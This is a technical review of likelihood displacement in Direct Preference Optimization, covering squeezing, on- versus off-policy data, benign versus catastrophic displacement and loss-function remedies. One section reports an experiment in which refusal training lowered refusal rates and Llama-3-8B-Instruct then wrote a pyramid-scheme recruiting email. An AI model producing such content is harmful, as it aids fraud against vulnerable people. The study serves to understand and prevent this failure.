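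At β = 0.1, that range corresponds to margins of about 14 to 46. At the lower end, the weight is still 40% of its starting value, which supports their point, but at the upper end it is only 2%. A more basic gap in DPO's protection is that the weight depends only on the margin, so at the start of training an off-policy response with a log-probability of −500 gets the same full weight as one with a log-probability of −50.

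Zhang and colleagues also describe squeezing as a mismatch between loss and gradient, in which an easy negative has almost no loss but can still have a large gradient. This description is less convincing for DPO, where the loss and the weight on the gradient shrink almost in proportion. If the predicted chance that the preferred response wins is 99%, the loss is about 0.01 and the weight is 0.01 · β.

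To test their diagnosis, they multiplied the rejected response's term in the loss by a factor that approaches zero as the response becomes very unlikely. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 72 billion parameters, and averaged the results over five runs:

| Method | Image captions (COCO, CIDEr score) | MMMU accuracy | MMBench accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% | 84.9% |
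| Their method | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |

MMMU and MMBench broadly test how well models answer questions about images. The improvement is consistent with easy negatives being harmful, but the full method also included a modified SFT stage and used mainly on-policy rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues report that the factor on the rejected term contributed most to the gains. But better benchmark scores don't show that probability had been moving to the model's top choices, as squeezing predicts.

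*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* distinguishes squeezing from likelihood displacement and reports a result it describes as consistent with squeezing. With an added SFT term, the implicit reward of rejected responses fell to −14.2, while that of preferred responses stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. Almost all of the margin therefore came from pushing down the rejected responses. This is weak evidence for squeezing in particular, because it doesn't show which outputs gained the probability.

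Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run provides more direct support. The most likely output gained probability while both the preferred and rejected responses lost it, which repeats the main pattern from Ren and Sutherland's experiment using one of the same models. Mouiche and Bahi attribute the problem to negative gradients on very unlikely responses, not to negative gradients in general, and their method weakens the update in those cases.

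## How much off-policy data are to blame

Off-policy pairs are an obvious possible cause of the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses. They contain many responses that the policy would almost never write, and pushing down an unlikely response makes the squeezing effect strong. In *3D-Properties*, Baichuan2-33B, a Chinese and English model with 33 billion parameters, assigned an average log-probability of −0.36 per token to its own rejected maths solutions and −1.12 to those written by another model, Qwen1.5-7B. Over 300 tokens, the totals would be about −109 and −336.

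Off-policy data do not reliably explain why preferred responses become less likely. If they were the cause, the likelihood of preferred responses should fall when others wrote the pair, but not when the model wrote both responses itself. But Pang's team saw it fall on maths solutions that came almost entirely from the model being trained, and several experiments found that it rose on pairs from other writers.

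### Better results, lower likelihood

The strongest practical argument against off-policy data is that on-policy DPO often produces a better model. *3D-Properties* tested this on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each training problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Off-policy preferred solutions came from the dataset, and off-policy rejected solutions came from Qwen. Pairing each source of preferred solutions with each source of rejected ones gave four training sets, each used for one epoch at β = 0.1.

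GPT-4 then graded the trained models' solutions to test problems from MATH and from SuperCLUE-Math, which played no part in training. The table shows the change in log-probability per token and the share of solutions with full marks:

| Model trained | Preferred from | Rejected from | Change for y+ | Change for y− | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% | 52.8% |
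| 13B | dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% | 47.9% |
| 13B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| 13B | dataset | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% | 39.5% |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | −0.003 | −0.004 | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| 33B | dataset | Baichuan2-33B | +0.158 | −0.073 | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| 33B | Baichuan2-33B | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 28.2% | 74.8% |
| 33B | dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 28.6% | 80.2% |

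Before DPO, the 13B model scored 6.0% on MATH and 46.3% on SuperCLUE-Math, and the 33B model scored 25.7% and 79.5%. For the 13B model, only the pairs in which Baichuan2-33B wrote both responses improved both scores. For the 33B model, those pairs gave the best score on MATH and tied for the best on SuperCLUE-Math. The paper cites Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) as agreeing that on-policy DPO works better.

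The two runs where Baichuan2-33B had written both responses had the best scores, but they were also the only runs in which the preferred solutions lost probability. In all six runs with off-policy data, the preferred solutions gained probability. The paper attributes the better scores to the slow decline of the rejected solutions, which did occur in those two runs but did not keep the preferred solutions from becoming less likely.

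The 13B model's "on-policy" data were only approximately on-policy. The model couldn't generate enough good solutions, so it was trained on the 33B model's solutions, on the grounds that the two models' outputs have nearly the same distribution. But the 13B model assigned the preferred solutions a log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model, which casts doubt on that similarity.

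That leaves the 33B run as the only strictly on-policy one, and its fall was tiny. For 300-token solutions, the fall was about 0.8 log units and the margin grew by only 0.3. The same calculation for the 13B model gives a fall of 15 and a margin of 2.7. The sets that paired a Baichuan solution with one from another source produced margins of roughly 70 to 107.

Such large margins may be a bad sign, because when one writer supplies the preferred responses and another the rejected ones, the policy can separate them by style without learning much about which solution is correct. That would be consistent with the weak scores of the mixed sets, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

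### Other reasons to sample from the policy

On-policy data can also help for reasons unrelated to displacement. Tajwar and colleagues trained models on artificial preferences about length, for which they knew the true reward. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the reference model rarely wrote the best responses. On-policy DPO learned faster than offline DPO on this task and reached a better result. In another task, the ideal length was 203 tokens, the average in the data, and all the methods did about equally well.

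This pattern suggests that on-policy sampling helps through exploration. As the policy shifts towards shorter responses, on-policy sampling supplies new comparisons among responses that were rare at the start, whereas a fixed dataset must already include those comparisons. If good responses are already common, exploration adds little.

The quality of the responses can change along with their source. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs. The other trained on new candidates written by the reference model, with a reward model choosing the best one as the preferred response. The second version won 52.7% of comparisons with the first, and 58.6% after another round of sampling and training. Both gains reflect the reward model's selection as well as the change in who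 wrote the responses, and the larger gain also reflects extra training.

The same paper analyses a simplified setting in which each answer is a number and the reward falls with the squared distance from the correct one. The policy is a normal distribution, so there are no similar texts to interfere with each other. When the policy is far from the target, using the best of several samples as one of the two responses should still help in theory, because it tends to strengthen the training signal. Better sampling can therefore help even when the usual causes of displacement are absent.

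### Opposite outcomes on two datasets

Tajwar and colleagues also tracked the likelihood of held-out responses in two full-scale DPO runs. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, both the preferred and the rejected responses became less likely throughout training. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The UltraFeedback responses came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models, so training on off-policy data does not always lower the likelihood of preferred responses.

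The AlpacaFarm run may even have been the one that used on-policy data. In the paper's tests of on-policy sampling on that benchmark, Pythia-1.4B wrote both responses in each pair and a reward model labelled them. If the likelihood run used the same pairs, the likelihood of the preferred responses fell with on-policy data and rose with off-policy data.

The team attributes the contrast to the response pairs and to model capacity. An UltraFeedback pair can contain one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, which the team expects to differ more in meaning than two samples from the same small model. Raising the likelihood of one response while lowering that of the other should also be easier with a larger model.

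Both explanations are plausible, but the two runs can't separate them because the model, the dataset and the training before DPO all changed together. Mistral had gone through SFT on UltraChat responses written by GPT-3.5, so the UltraFeedback responses may have been closer to its own output distribution than one would expect of off-policy data.

On UltraFeedback, Mouiche and Bahi found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell with Pythia-410M and rose slightly with LLaMA-7B, so the direction can change with the model even when the dataset is the same. Razin and colleagues found that it can also change with the same model across subsets of UltraFeedback selected by CHES score, so model capacity can't be the whole explanation.

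### More prompts, same author

Tajwar and colleagues used a much smaller problem to study the effect of dataset size. Each prompt was a single token from a vocabulary of 100, and each response was a sequence of ten tokens. The reference model generated both responses in every pair. With few prompts, training raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. With more prompts, the probability of both fell, while that of responses outside the dataset rose.

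All of these runs started with only on-policy pairs, so the number of prompts made the difference. The team attributes this to dataset size relative to model capacity. Interference between examples would produce the same pattern.

The length of training also matters. In the *3D-Properties* simulation where the probability of preferred responses first rose and then fell, each preferred and rejected response started at 0.12, the paper's on-policy setting. To imitate off-policy data, the paper lowered the starting probability to 0.02. The side effects were mildest when both kinds of response started at 0.12, because the rejected ones took longer to become very unlikely. But starting on-policy only delayed the fall in the probability of preferred responses. As training continues on a fixed set, the rejected responses become as improbable as off-policy ones.

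### Refusals from the model and from elsewhere

Razin and colleagues made the most direct comparison of self-written and external pairs by training two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For the on-policy version, each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. Refusals were preferred, and if both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. For the external version, the team used human-labelled responses from a range of other models, always preferring a refusal to a non-refusal.

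| Training pairs | Change in log π(y+ \| x), Gemma-2B-IT | Change in log π(y+ \| x), Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-written, all | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Self-written, the 5% least similar | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| Written by other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

This is the opposite of what we would expect if off-policy data were to blame. Runs with IPO instead of DPO gave the same signs in all three rows.

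But the two sets of pairs also differed in ways other than authorship. The external pairs always contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, whereas more than 70% of the self-written pairs consisted of two refusals. The learning rate was also five times lower for the external pairs because, for each dataset, the team chose the highest rate that kept training stable.

The middle row helps with the first of these problems. It covers the pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, trained at the same learning rate as the full self-written set. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell less than with the full set, as the similarity explanation predicts, but still fell a lot. This suggests that similarity doesn't account for the whole contrast with the external pairs, though the subset has only about 18 pairs.

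Part of the remainder may arise because the model already fits its own responses well, so their likelihood has less room to rise than that of external responses. The lower learning rate could also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

Length is an unlikely explanation here. Refusals often take a sentence or two, while harmful answers tend to be much longer, so the rejected response was probably the longer one in most of the external pairs. That should have made the preferred responses' likelihood more prone to fall, but it rose.

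### Winning more often than the policy expects

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* approaches the question from theory, by asking when a DPO step raises a given response y. Let f(x, y) be its implicit reward. Against an opponent y′, the policy implies that y wins with probability

Q = σ(f(x, y) − f(x, y′))

If y actually wins with probability P, the expected loss on this comparison is

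−P · log Q − (1 − P) · log(1 − Q)

The derivative of this loss with respect to f(x, y) is Q − P. A step against the gradient therefore raises y if it wins more often than the policy implies, and lowers it if it wins less often. Averaging over all the opponents in the data gives the paper's theorem:

change in f(x, y) ≈ 2α · d(x, y) · (P_true − P_implied) · (∂f/∂θ)²

α is the learning rate, d(x, y) is how often the response occurs in the data, and the last factor measures how strongly the parameters θ affect the response's implicit reward. P_true and P_implied are the averages of P and Q over the opponents.

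A good response can lose probability without anything having gone wrong. At the start of DPO, the policy implies that each response has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, so a response that wins 70% of its comparisons will rise in probability. Against stronger opponents, the same response might win only 30% and fall. The threshold also changes during training. Once the policy implies an 80% chance of winning, a response that wins 70% of the time loses probability because the implied chance was too high.

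The sampling distribution determines how often a response appears and which other responses it is compared with. A response that never appears has d = 0 and receives no direct correction. In an off-policy dataset, this applies to most of the responses the policy itself would generate.

However, this doesn't explain displacement in a typical dataset, where each preferred response appears once and wins its only comparison. Its observed win rate is 100%, which is higher than any probability the policy can imply. The paper's version of the theorem for finite datasets therefore predicts that the likelihood of every such response will rise, whether it came from the policy or another source.

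The prediction held in the paper's one-step experiment on a single pair, but on a full dataset the likelihood of many preferred responses fell. The theorem includes the direct effect of training on each response but leaves out the side effects of training on others, including the rejected response in the same pair.

The theorem is thus more useful for understanding what the data can correct than for predicting displacement. If probability moves to a poor response that the dataset doesn't contain, no comparison pushes that response's probability back down. Under repeated on-policy sampling, the response is likely to appear in a later batch and lose its comparison. A fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction, even if the model wrote the pairs itself.

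### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

Fresh samples don't remove the side effects of negative gradients either. GRPO trains on responses the model has just written, yet it can have a similar effect on correct responses, which Ren calls lazy likelihood displacement. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) argues that on-policy training can also concentrate probability through its positive updates. The model's internal representations of different contexts are often similar (the average cosine was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B), so rewarding a token in one context also tends to make it more likely in others. The policy sampled that token itself, so it was probably already fairly likely. In Tomihari's GRPO experiments, the model's predictions became more concentrated. This mechanism explains a loss of diversity, not a drop in the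 likelihood of correct responses, but the experiments show that predictions can sharpen without off-policy data.

### Which property matters

"Off-policy" describes who wrote a response, which the training program doesn't use. Training depends on how probable the responses are under the policy and how their gradients interact. Tajwar and colleagues prove a result about this interaction that holds regardless of who wrote the responses. If the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses have an average inner product of zero or less throughout training, adding the negative gradient leaves the preferred responses at least as likely as they would be without it.

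Some typical features of off-policy pairs favour a rise in the preferred response's likelihood. The preferred response is often unlikely under the model, so it has more room to gain. In the runs with Baichuan2-33B, preferred solutions from the dataset gained 0.158 and 0.057 per token, while the model's own gained 0.002 at most. Responses from different writers may also be less similar, which reduces the overlap between their gradients.

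The low probability of the rejected response is the feature of off-policy data most likely to do damage. The best evidence is an experiment in which Ren and Sutherland included rejected responses in SFT. The likelihood of the other responses then fell more slowly during DPO, even though the preference pairs and their sources were unchanged.

But a low probability for the rejected response doesn't determine what happens to the preferred one. Baichuan's preferred solutions gained probability in all four runs with rejected solutions from Qwen, even though those rejected solutions were unlikely under the policy. Similarity within the pair, interference from other examples and the room left for improvement can all outweigh the effect of that low probability. To measure how much this effect contributes, an experiment would have to vary the rejected response's starting probability while holding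 the pair's similarity, the model and the learning rate fixed, and none of these comparisons does that.

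## Where the lost probability goes and when it does harm

Probabilities add up to one, so other responses gain whatever the preferred and rejected responses lose during DPO. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those other responses are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

Suppose a model has only five possible answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", and a training pair prefers the full sentence with Canberra to the full sentence with Sydney:

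| Response | Before DPO | Benign outcome | Catastrophic outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra." (preferred) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "Canberra." | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| "It's Canberra." | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney." (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Melbourne." | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Total for correct answers | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

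In both outcomes, the preferred response loses half its probability, the margin grows to 1.1, and the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.640. The training curves for this pair would be identical, even though the model becomes much more accurate in one outcome and much less accurate in the other.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes a model that extracted details from company filings and often gave correct answers that differed from the expected wording. Partway through training, 98.8% of its answers were correct when the scorer accepted harmless variants, such as "1" for "Item 1". Only 61.6% matched the expected text exactly, which looked like a collapse.

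The model almost never repeats a long response word for word, so users notice a change in that response's probability only if the change also affects the many similar responses the model does write.

The two definitions don't cover every case. If the preferred response was the best of twelve samples, probability might move to responses that are slightly worse but still better than the model's usual output. That shift isn't strictly benign, but it improves the model.

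### Training a model to refuse

The clearest case of harm comes from an experiment by Razin and colleagues, who trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using response pairs that each model had generated itself. The prompts were about 370 requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Training lasted one epoch at β = 0.1 with 32 pairs per batch, or only about a dozen updates.

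Both models already refused most of the requests. After DPO, they refused far fewer:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change in log of refusal rate | Average change in log π(y+ \| x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −0.38 | −59.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −0.80 | −48.1 |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out ones. Before training, for example, Llama twice declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

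The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this result. The preference pairs were poorly suited to that aim. More than 70% of them contained two refusals, and in those pairs the negative gradient lowered the probability of a refusal whichever one was preferred. The paper compares this with the one-token experiments, where preferring No over Never could raise the probability of Yes. Choosing the preferred refusal at random instead of with a reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals wasn't the cause.

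A follow-up experiment complicates this account. The team trained each model separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals. In both cases, preferred responses lost probability and refusal rates dropped. If probability moved from a response to its opposite, training on two non-refusals should have made refusals more common. Perhaps the positive gradient on one harmful answer made other harmful answers more likely, but the experiment doesn't test this.

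The last two columns of the table show that the likelihood of a single response is only loosely related to the model's behaviour. Llama's preferred responses became about 10²¹ times less likely on average, while refusals as a group became only 2.2 times less common. When training used only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, preferred responses still became less likely, but both models refused more often than before training.

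It is uncertain how far these results extend to larger safety datasets. The models were small, and the learning rate was 50 times that of the team's one-token and CHES experiments, so a lower rate might have done less damage.

### Tasks with few correct answers

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* connects displacement to poor results in maths and reasoning, arguing that only a few responses to such problems are correct. A maths solution can be worded in many ways, but a single wrong digit can spoil any of them. Suppose a solution has 20 tokens that must be right. If the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, it solves the problem 82% of the time, but at 0.98 this falls to 67%. In an open-ended answer, moving 1% of the probability at each token to reasonable alternatives would only vary the wording.

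Pal's team had reported a decline in maths and reasoning in *Smaug*, but the results that Pang and colleagues published two months later were more mixed. Besides GSM8K, they tested Llama-2-70B-Chat on the harder MATH problems and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | Before training | DPO only | SFT on preferred solutions | SFT, then DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
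| GSM8K | 55.6% | 61.8% | 65.2% | 60.3% |
| MATH | 12.5% | 12.4% | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 82.8% | 79.8% | 83.5% |

DPO after SFT erased much or all of SFT's gains on both maths tests, but it helped on ARC-Challenge. This may be because ARC-Challenge is multiple choice, so a model can choose the right answer despite faulty reasoning.

The likelihood of the preferred solutions doesn't explain this pattern. Under plain DPO, it fell on GSM8K, where accuracy rose by six points, and rose slightly on MATH, where accuracy didn't improve.

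DPO can also leave a model's maths performance almost unchanged. In *Surgical Post-Training*, Lin and Han (2026) collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and had Gemini 2.5 Pro correct them with as few edits as possible. They used about 4,000 pairs, with the corrected solution as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. DPO moved the average score on six maths tests only from 46.8% to 46.9%. SFT on the corrected solutions alone reached 50.5%, so the data could teach the model something. A loss that separately raises the likelihood of the correct solution and lowers that of the wrong one reached 52.1%.

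During DPO, the implicit reward of the corrected solutions stopped growing, while that of the wrong ones fell steeply. Lin and Han conclude that ranking two responses suits subjective tasks such as creative writing, where one response only needs to be better than the other, but not problems with a right answer. Consistent with this view, the same DPO run raised the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 83.0% to 84.7%. But it also raised accuracy on reasoning about the game Connect 4 from 10.9% to 31.8%, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakness of DPO on reasoning tasks.

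The damage is clearer in tasks that require an exact output. *PVminerLLM2* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained models to label patient messages with a fixed set of 8 codes and 33 sub-codes. The preferred response was the correct annotation, and the rejected one was a copy with a label swapped, removed or added. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO lowered the F1 score for codes from 76.97% after SFT to 70.24%, and the score for sub-codes fell by a similar amount.

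Fodeh and colleagues name the falling likelihood of preferred outputs as the main cause. As evidence, they report that adding a term to raise the probability of preferred tokens the model was unsure about increased the score to 77.88%. This supports their diagnosis but doesn't prove it, since such a term also trains the model further on the correct labels.

Protecting the preferred response doesn't always help this clearly. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared variants of DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO-Positive, the method from *Smaug* that penalises a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, averaged 53.6% over five runs, against 49.8% for plain DPO. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the 19 variants tested.

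Keeping the preferred responses likely doesn't protect tasks that the preference pairs don't cover. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, an SFT term kept the preferred responses about as likely as before. Accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories fell by 30 percentage points. The sorting task required only a label as the answer. No training pair involved that task, and most pairs favoured long, detailed prose. The study had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether plain DPO would have done more damage.

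DPO can nevertheless work well when answers are strictly right or wrong. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained agents to solve problems with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In non-tied comparisons with an untrained 9-billion-parameter agent, the 4-billion-parameter agent won 61.2% after SFT and 69.9% after DPO.

### When lower likelihood goes with better answers

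Razin and colleagues note that developers have often used DPO successfully to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. Shi, Land and colleagues examined this directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private set of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the margin reaches a set size.

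Throughout training, they tracked the average log-probability per token of held-out preferred responses. They also had the models answer 433 other prompts, including coding and reasoning tasks. A reward model scored these answers and those of competing models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they converted the difference in scores into a probability of winning.

The models did best when the likelihood of preferred responses was neither very high nor very low. A simple curve fitted the relationship between likelihood and the chance of winning better than a straight line did, with 24% less error for the smaller model and 26% less for the larger one. A curve always fits at least as well as a line, but this improvement is substantial. Making preferred responses as likely as possible and rejected ones as unlikely as possible didn't give the best results either.

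Models that gave preferred responses a lower likelihood tended to use more varied phrases across their answers. Shi and colleagues think this variety helped the models handle new prompts, up to a point. Models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood tended to score better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. This fits the results on exact-answer tasks, since a factual question, unlike a request for advice, has few right answers.

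The study doesn't show that lower likelihood causes better answers. The team varied the likelihood mostly by changing the training settings and the number of steps, both of which can affect quality in other ways. A reward model also judged the answers, and its scores may differ from human preferences. It is safer to conclude that a moderate fall in likelihood is compatible with better answers, and that raising the likelihood further is not a reliable way to improve a model.

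### How to tell the two cases apart

In simple settings, theory can indicate which responses will gain probability. For ordinary responses, Razin and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether good or bad ones will gain it, so developers have to measure the outcome.

The most direct method is to sample answers from the model before and after training and grade them. The share of acceptable answers estimates their total probability, which is the bottom row of the Canberra table. With 400 independent samples and a share near 50%, the estimate is accurate to within about 5 percentage points. If the grader rejects correct answers because of their wording, benign displacement will look like a loss of ability. The prompts should also include tasks that the preference data don't cover, like the query sorting that got worse in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*.

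Scoring fixed answers can reveal smaller shifts. If a correct answer loses 1 log unit and a wrong one loses 3, the correct answer has become 7.4 times more likely relative to the wrong one, although both have fallen. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* made this comparison for the extraction task and found that correct answers became more likely relative to incorrect ones in all eight runs. But this method covers only the answers someone thought to include. If a task has a fixed set of labels, developers can avoid this problem by computing the probability of every label. If the total is less than 1, the rest has gone to invalid outputs.

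The preference margin is a poor guide to a model's capability. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7-billion-parameter models with DPO at many values of β. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the margin and performance on logic problems was −0.91, so selecting for a large margin would have favoured models that were worse at logic.

Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that require no grading. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, after an initial rise. Suppose the preferred response's next token has a probability of 0.70 and two alternatives have 0.20 and 0.10. If these change to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.56 bits, and the model's output becomes more varied. If they then change to 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, the entropy drops to 0.92 bits because one alternative now has most of the probability.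 The preferred token loses probability at both steps, but only the second step shows the warning sign. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often began to fall at the same point as the models' chance of winning.

The other sign is a decline in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. It appeared in the hinge-loss runs, where entropy kept rising while performance got worse. Probability was spreading to unlikely tokens, which makes answers more random and can lead a model to mix languages. Both signs take little enough compute to check throughout training, and are most useful for deciding when to stop and grade a sample.

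## Remedies that change the loss or the optimiser

DPO's loss does not prevent the preferred response's probability from falling, so most proposed remedies change the loss. They reward a high likelihood for the preferred response, set targets for the log-probabilities, or weaken the negative gradient. A few methods instead change the optimiser, so that the same preferences lead to different parameter updates.

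To keep the formulas short, let d+ be the change in the preferred response's log-probability since DPO began, and d− the same for the rejected response:

d+ = log(π(y+ | x) / π_ref(y+ | x))

d− = log(π(y− | x) / π_ref(y− | x))

The margin is d+ − d−, and the plain DPO loss is −log σ(β · (d+ − d−)).

### Holding up the preferred response

Pal and colleagues proposed one of the earliest remedies, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug*, the same paper that reported the fall. It subtracts a one-sided penalty from the margin:

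L = −log σ(β · (d+ − d− − λ · max(0, −d+)))

The penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. If its likelihood drops below that level, the penalty grows with the size of the drop, at a rate set by the constant λ.

In the earlier pair, both responses start at a log-probability of −100. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, if the preferred response rises to −90 and the rejected one falls to −110, there is no penalty and the loss is 0.127, as in plain DPO. If they fall to −110 and −130 instead, the plain DPO loss is still 0.127, but the penalty lowers the margin from 20 to −30 and raises the loss to 3.05.

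Once the preferred response has dropped below its reference level, a training step moves the parameters in proportion to (1 + λ) · g+ − g−, where g+ and g− are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. This step raises the preferred response's probability if 1 + λ is larger than g+ · g− / ‖g+‖². In the earlier example with g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), any λ above 1 is enough. The condition covers one pair at a time, so updates for other pairs can still lower the response's probability. The penalty also applies only below the reference level, so it adds no upward push once the response is above it.

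A simpler option is to add an SFT term to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ · log π(y+ | x) / n+

where n+ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. Pang's team used a term of this kind in their GSM8K experiment, where it gave an accuracy 11 points higher than plain DPO. Zhihan Liu and colleagues proposed the combination in 2024 under the name Regularized Preference Optimization.

The SFT term raises the likelihood of the preferred response with a constant weight, while the DPO term's weight shrinks as the margin grows. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a study from November 2026, used β = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, with log-probabilities averaged over tokens in both terms. At the start of training, the DPO term has a weight of 0.25 and the SFT term a weight of 0.5. By the time β times the margin reaches 7, roughly where the runs ended, the DPO weight has fallen to about 0.0005, so training is almost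 pure SFT on the preferred responses.

That shift in weights fits the temporary dip in this study. With the base model's weights unquantised, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses was 0.173 log units per token below its starting level partway through training, but only 0.028 below it at the end. These are falls of about 16% and 3% in a typical token's probability. The term therefore seems to have largely suppressed the fall, though the study had no run without the term to confirm this.

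The protection covered only the responses in the training pairs. On the study's test tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answers fell by 0.15 per token when the model extracted details from filings, 1.04 when it wrote structured tool calls and 1.47 when it sorted queries, the task on which accuracy dropped by 30 points.

### Giving the loss a target

Plain DPO always gains something from a wider margin. IPO, which has come up as a comparison in several experiments, replaces the loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

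L = (d+ − d− − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1 the target margin is 5. If a pair's margin exceeds 5, the next step narrows it. The preferred response's probability usually drops as the margin widens, so a finite target should limit that drop.

But IPO still depends only on the difference. The pair that starts at −100 and −100 has zero loss at −97.5 and −102.5, and also at −110 and −115. That fits the one-token experiments, where preferred tokens also lost probability under IPO.

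Cal-DPO, which Teng Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes this freedom. To a preference loss it adds a target for each response separately:

(d+ − 1/(2β))² + (d− + 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is for the preferred response to gain 5 log units and the rejected one to lose 5. If both start at a log-likelihood of −100, the two squared-error terms are zero at −95 and −105. At −110 and −120 the margin is still 10, but each response is 15 below its target, so the terms add up to 450.

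Cal-DPO squares errors measured in log units, so its loss grows quickly and is hard to compare with DPO's. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* lists Cal-DPO among the methods with pathological training because its loss ended between 10 and 45. However, missing the target by 3 log units on each of the two responses would add 18 to the loss. The trained models were also no worse than those from plain DPO, so the high loss may be a poor measure of training quality.

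SquaredPO, from Pipano and colleagues, follows from their argument that the penalty behind DPO allows an optimum where both responses have lost probability. Their alternative penalty leads to this loss:

L = −log σ(β · (d+ · exp(−d+) − d− · exp(−d−)))

Unlike in DPO, each change in log-probability has its own factor. The factor is 1 when the response has its reference probability and about 20 when its log-probability has fallen by 3. Pipano and colleagues interpret this factor as a β that adapts to each response. If a preferred response loses probability, its effective β rises, which should raise that probability again.

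The formula also makes SquaredPO's updates weaken while both responses' log-probabilities are still close to where they started, which may matter as much. At β = 0.01, the value in the paper's main experiment, DPO needs a margin of 100 log units to represent a 73% preference. SquaredPO represents the same preference if the preferred response's log-probability stays unchanged and the rejected response's falls by 3.4.

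Both responses can still become less likely. If d+ and d− go from −1 and −3 to −2 and −4, the margin is still 2, but the expression that β multiplies rises from 58 to 204, so the loss decreases. Once the rejected response has fallen, the factor strengthens the push on it even more than it strengthens the push on the preferred one.

Under SquaredPO, preferred responses still became less likely on average, but by much less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct run, only 4.21% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in all three later epochs, compared with 99.63% under DPO.

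### Weakening the push on the rejected response

If the negative gradient does the damage, an obvious remedy is to make it smaller. DPO-Shift, the method from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor f between 0 and 1:

L = −log σ(β · (d+ − f · d−))

A step now moves the parameters in proportion to g+ − f · g−, and the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to ‖g+‖² − f · (g+ · g−). The smaller f is, the better for the preferred response, provided the two gradients overlap. The example with g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1) also shows the price:

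| f | Change for y+ | Change for y− | Change in margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (plain DPO) | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.75 | −0.25 |

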